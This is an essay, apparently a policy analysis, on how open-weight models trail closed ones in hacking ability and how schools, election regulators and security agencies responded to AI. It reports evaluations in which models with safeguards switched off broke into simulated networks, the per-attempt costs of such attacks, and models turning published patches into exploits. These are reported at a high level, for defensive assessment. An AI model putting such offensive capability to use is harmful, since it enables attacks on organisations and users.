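| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | A 32-step attack on a simulated network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
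| GLM-5.2 | AISI | A 32-step attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Overall ability | About 3 months |

The same model can be five months behind on one test and eight on another. Both models that AISI tested did relatively better on short tasks than on the long attack, which requires hours of planning and recovering from mistakes. AISI had fewer long tests and treats them as weaker evidence. It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking knowledge or because they failed to keep track of the plan. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months for a different ability, understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

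The measured lag also depends on whether developers have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions. The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. If so, Raschka's estimate of three months is probably too short.

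Old tests also make the gap between leading closed models and open-weight ones look smaller than it is. On a set of tests from the period, SemiAnalysis scored OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, at 94.1. By then OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained to reason at length, but scores on these tests were too high to show much of its advantage.

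A good general score also doesn't guarantee a good hacking score. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index at its release in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

For defenders, the most relevant recent estimate is that open-weight models match a closed model's hacking ability six to seven months after its release. Any access defenders get before that release adds to their head start. This estimate is uncertain because developers may reach a given level privately long before anyone outside can measure it, and AISI warns that earlier lags don't predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. Those jumps have been large. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards switched off, both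 models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model could do the same around the spring of 2027.

### What schools did after ChatGPT

Schools had no head start, because OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone on the first day. Los Angeles blocked it on school networks within two weeks, and New York City followed in January 2023. New York lifted its block in May. David Banks, then the city's schools chancellor, wrote in Chalkbeat that the initial fear had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers.

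Help for teachers came more slowly. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, 23% of American school districts said they had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2023, and 48% by autumn 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, the country's two largest school districts changed direction again. New York announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York had earlier moved from a ban to acceptance, so its new policy was a partial return to the ban.

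There was little evidence to guide any of these decisions. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

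This doesn't show that the bans are wrong. If the benefits for young children are uncertain, they may lose little if schools keep AI out of their classrooms for a while. But a general ban removes the uses that looked more promising, and a school can't stop a student from having a chatbot write an essay at home, which looks like the worst use.

The districts could have learned much more from their own decisions. Suppose New York had started its ban a year early in 100 randomly chosen schools and compared them with 100 others, testing 100 students in each school. If 15% of the variation in test scores lies between schools, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, a moderate effect for a school policy. Using the students' earlier scores would make the estimate more precise. The districts carried out what Bernardi and colleagues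 call a response three times without measuring its effect.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

OpenAI listed misleading news articles and impersonation among the dangers of GPT-2 in 2019, which gave election officials seven years' warning before the 2026 midterms. Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of possible response to election interference. Governments can make it a crime (avoidance), platforms can label AI-made material and help people trace a picture's origin (defence), and in extreme cases a country can hold the vote again (remedy), as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after other kinds of failure.

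American lawmakers mostly chose to require labels on deceptive AI-made media in campaigns. By 2025 more than half of the states had laws on such media, and many of these laws require a disclosure. Google and Meta had introduced disclosure rules for political advertisements before the 2024 election.

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That implies they spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so the 2024 figure may be far too low. Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90% of the advertisements.

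By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The true undisclosed share may be higher, since videos that disclose AI use are easier to find. Not every undisclosed use broke a law. Some campaigns used AI instead of buying stock footage, which deceives nobody about a candidate. At the other extreme, one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue.

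Partial labelling may mislead voters who trust it. Suppose 20% of advertisements use AI and 30% of those carry a label. Then about 15% of the unlabelled advertisements use AI, but a viewer may take the missing label as a sign that the footage is real.

The spending shows that campaigns thought the advertisements were worth promoting, but none of this evidence measures whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind. In experiments with GPT-2, Kreps and McCain had found that readers can believe a fake story without changing their views on policy.

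Regulators reacted faster to fake phone calls. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February, 18 days later, the Federal Communications Commission announced that an existing law on automated calls also covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the consultant responsible $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges. The commission hadn't prepared for this use of AI, but it already had a relevant law and the power to interpret it, and it could identify the person to fine.

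### AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

Computer security had the clearest warnings. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in April. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

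Software makers responded by fixing far more flaws. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October, according to Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Maintainers of smaller open-source projects had much more trouble keeping up with the reports from Project Glasswing.

The NCSC has nonetheless seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers combine automated hacking tools, which security professionals built to test their own defences, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily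 rate was about eight times higher in October. Officials suspect AI in many of these cases but have not confirmed it in all of them.

The price of an attempt helps explain the timing. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest, but an attacker who needs only one poorly defended target out of thousands can afford many failed attempts.

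The NCSC also found that attackers were not using any new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency has an interest in this conclusion, since giving such advice is its job. It can also count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and more sophisticated attackers are better at staying hidden. Even so, the finding suggests that Glasswing's partners spent much of the head start on a different problem. They were looking for unknown flaws, while many of the attackers who arrived in September used known ones.

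Organisations could have fixed those vulnerabilities at any time. Horne blames vulnerabilities that people have "tolerated for far too long", and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) cites years of buying "tech on the cheap". Before AI, organisations could often get away with poor security because human attackers had limited time. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells every organisation that this has changed.

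Installing updates promptly has also become more urgent. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Mythos Preview had stood out for similar work in the spring, and about six months later anyone could download a model able to do some of it.

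### Did the head start in security make a difference?

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, thinks people exaggerated the danger. In early October he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, that little had changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for such an expensive and difficult period.

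His argument has two weaknesses. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but didn't quite match it, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's index against 165. More importantly, GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent about half a year repairing software. A mild result in September can't show what would have happened in April, when Firefox still had the flaws that Mozilla later fixed, and it is equally consistent with the delay having worked.

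Counts of exploited flaws don't settle the matter either. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November, and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That is about 1,400 flaws, more than twice as many as in 2025. But officials quoted at the NCSC's launch in early November had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries. The two claims may rest on different counts, because it can take months for anyone to notice that attackers are using a flaw.

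### The weaknesses in current cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can repair the affected methods, and people have to replace them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

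OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about their findings first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for a faster move to the new standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the findings prompted this warning. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and won't publish their methods. Johnson (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), so outsiders don't have to rely only on the two companies.

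This warning was much easier to give safely than most of those under Project Glasswing. Unlike a software patch, a switch to a new kind of encryption doesn't reveal what was wrong with the old one, though other researchers do learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

The replacements already existed because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. The US government published its first finished post-quantum standards in August 2024, and had earlier set 2035 as the target for its own switch to them. Because the danger and the deadline were both distant, many organisations put off the work, apparently including the AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI say they had planned to finish several years from now. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

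That gives them less than seven months, about as long as open-weight models currently trail in hacking. The comparison is loose because nobody has measured the lag for mathematical discoveries, and another developer could find the same weaknesses next week. Organisations with fewer engineers will take longer, especially those with hard-to-update equipment such as payment terminals and industrial machines. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded to decrypt later.

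### Do institutions prepare before a technology is in use?

A pessimist would say that institutions prepare only once a technology is in use, and the experience of schools supports this view. Until attacks increased, many organisations also ignored basic security precautions that the NCSC had recommended for years. Even the FCC acted only after voters had received fake calls.

But some people did prepare early. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US government research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread. Mozilla repaired Firefox before the public had a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI are replacing their cryptography before anyone is known to have attacked it with the new findings. In these cases somebody gave a specific warning to people who could act on it, and the cryptography work also had a deadline.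 The GPT-2 warning, by contrast, was a general announcement that fake text was coming, with no request to any particular group and no deadline.

These cases favour the more optimistic view, but they are not a fair test of it. Anthropic chose partners it expected to respond, and a software flaw is easier to describe in a warning than a change in how children learn. A warning with a deadline can also fail. The makers of nudification apps knew for months when the EU's ban would begin, yet most of the leading sites were still up on the first day. They earn money from the harm, whereas Mozilla would have suffered from a successful attack on Firefox and employed the people who could prevent one.

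A warning seems to work best when it reaches someone who can fix the problem and stands to lose if it isn't fixed. If no such person exists, a government may have to create one by making somebody liable or by giving a regulator powers before they are needed. New Hampshire's fake calls are a good argument for doing this in advance, because the FCC took 18 days to act even with a law already in place.

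The move to new cryptography should provide better evidence than any of these examples, because outsiders can measure part of it. Any computer that connects to a website can check which kinds of encryption the site accepts, so by next summer researchers will be able to count how many organisations acted on the warning.
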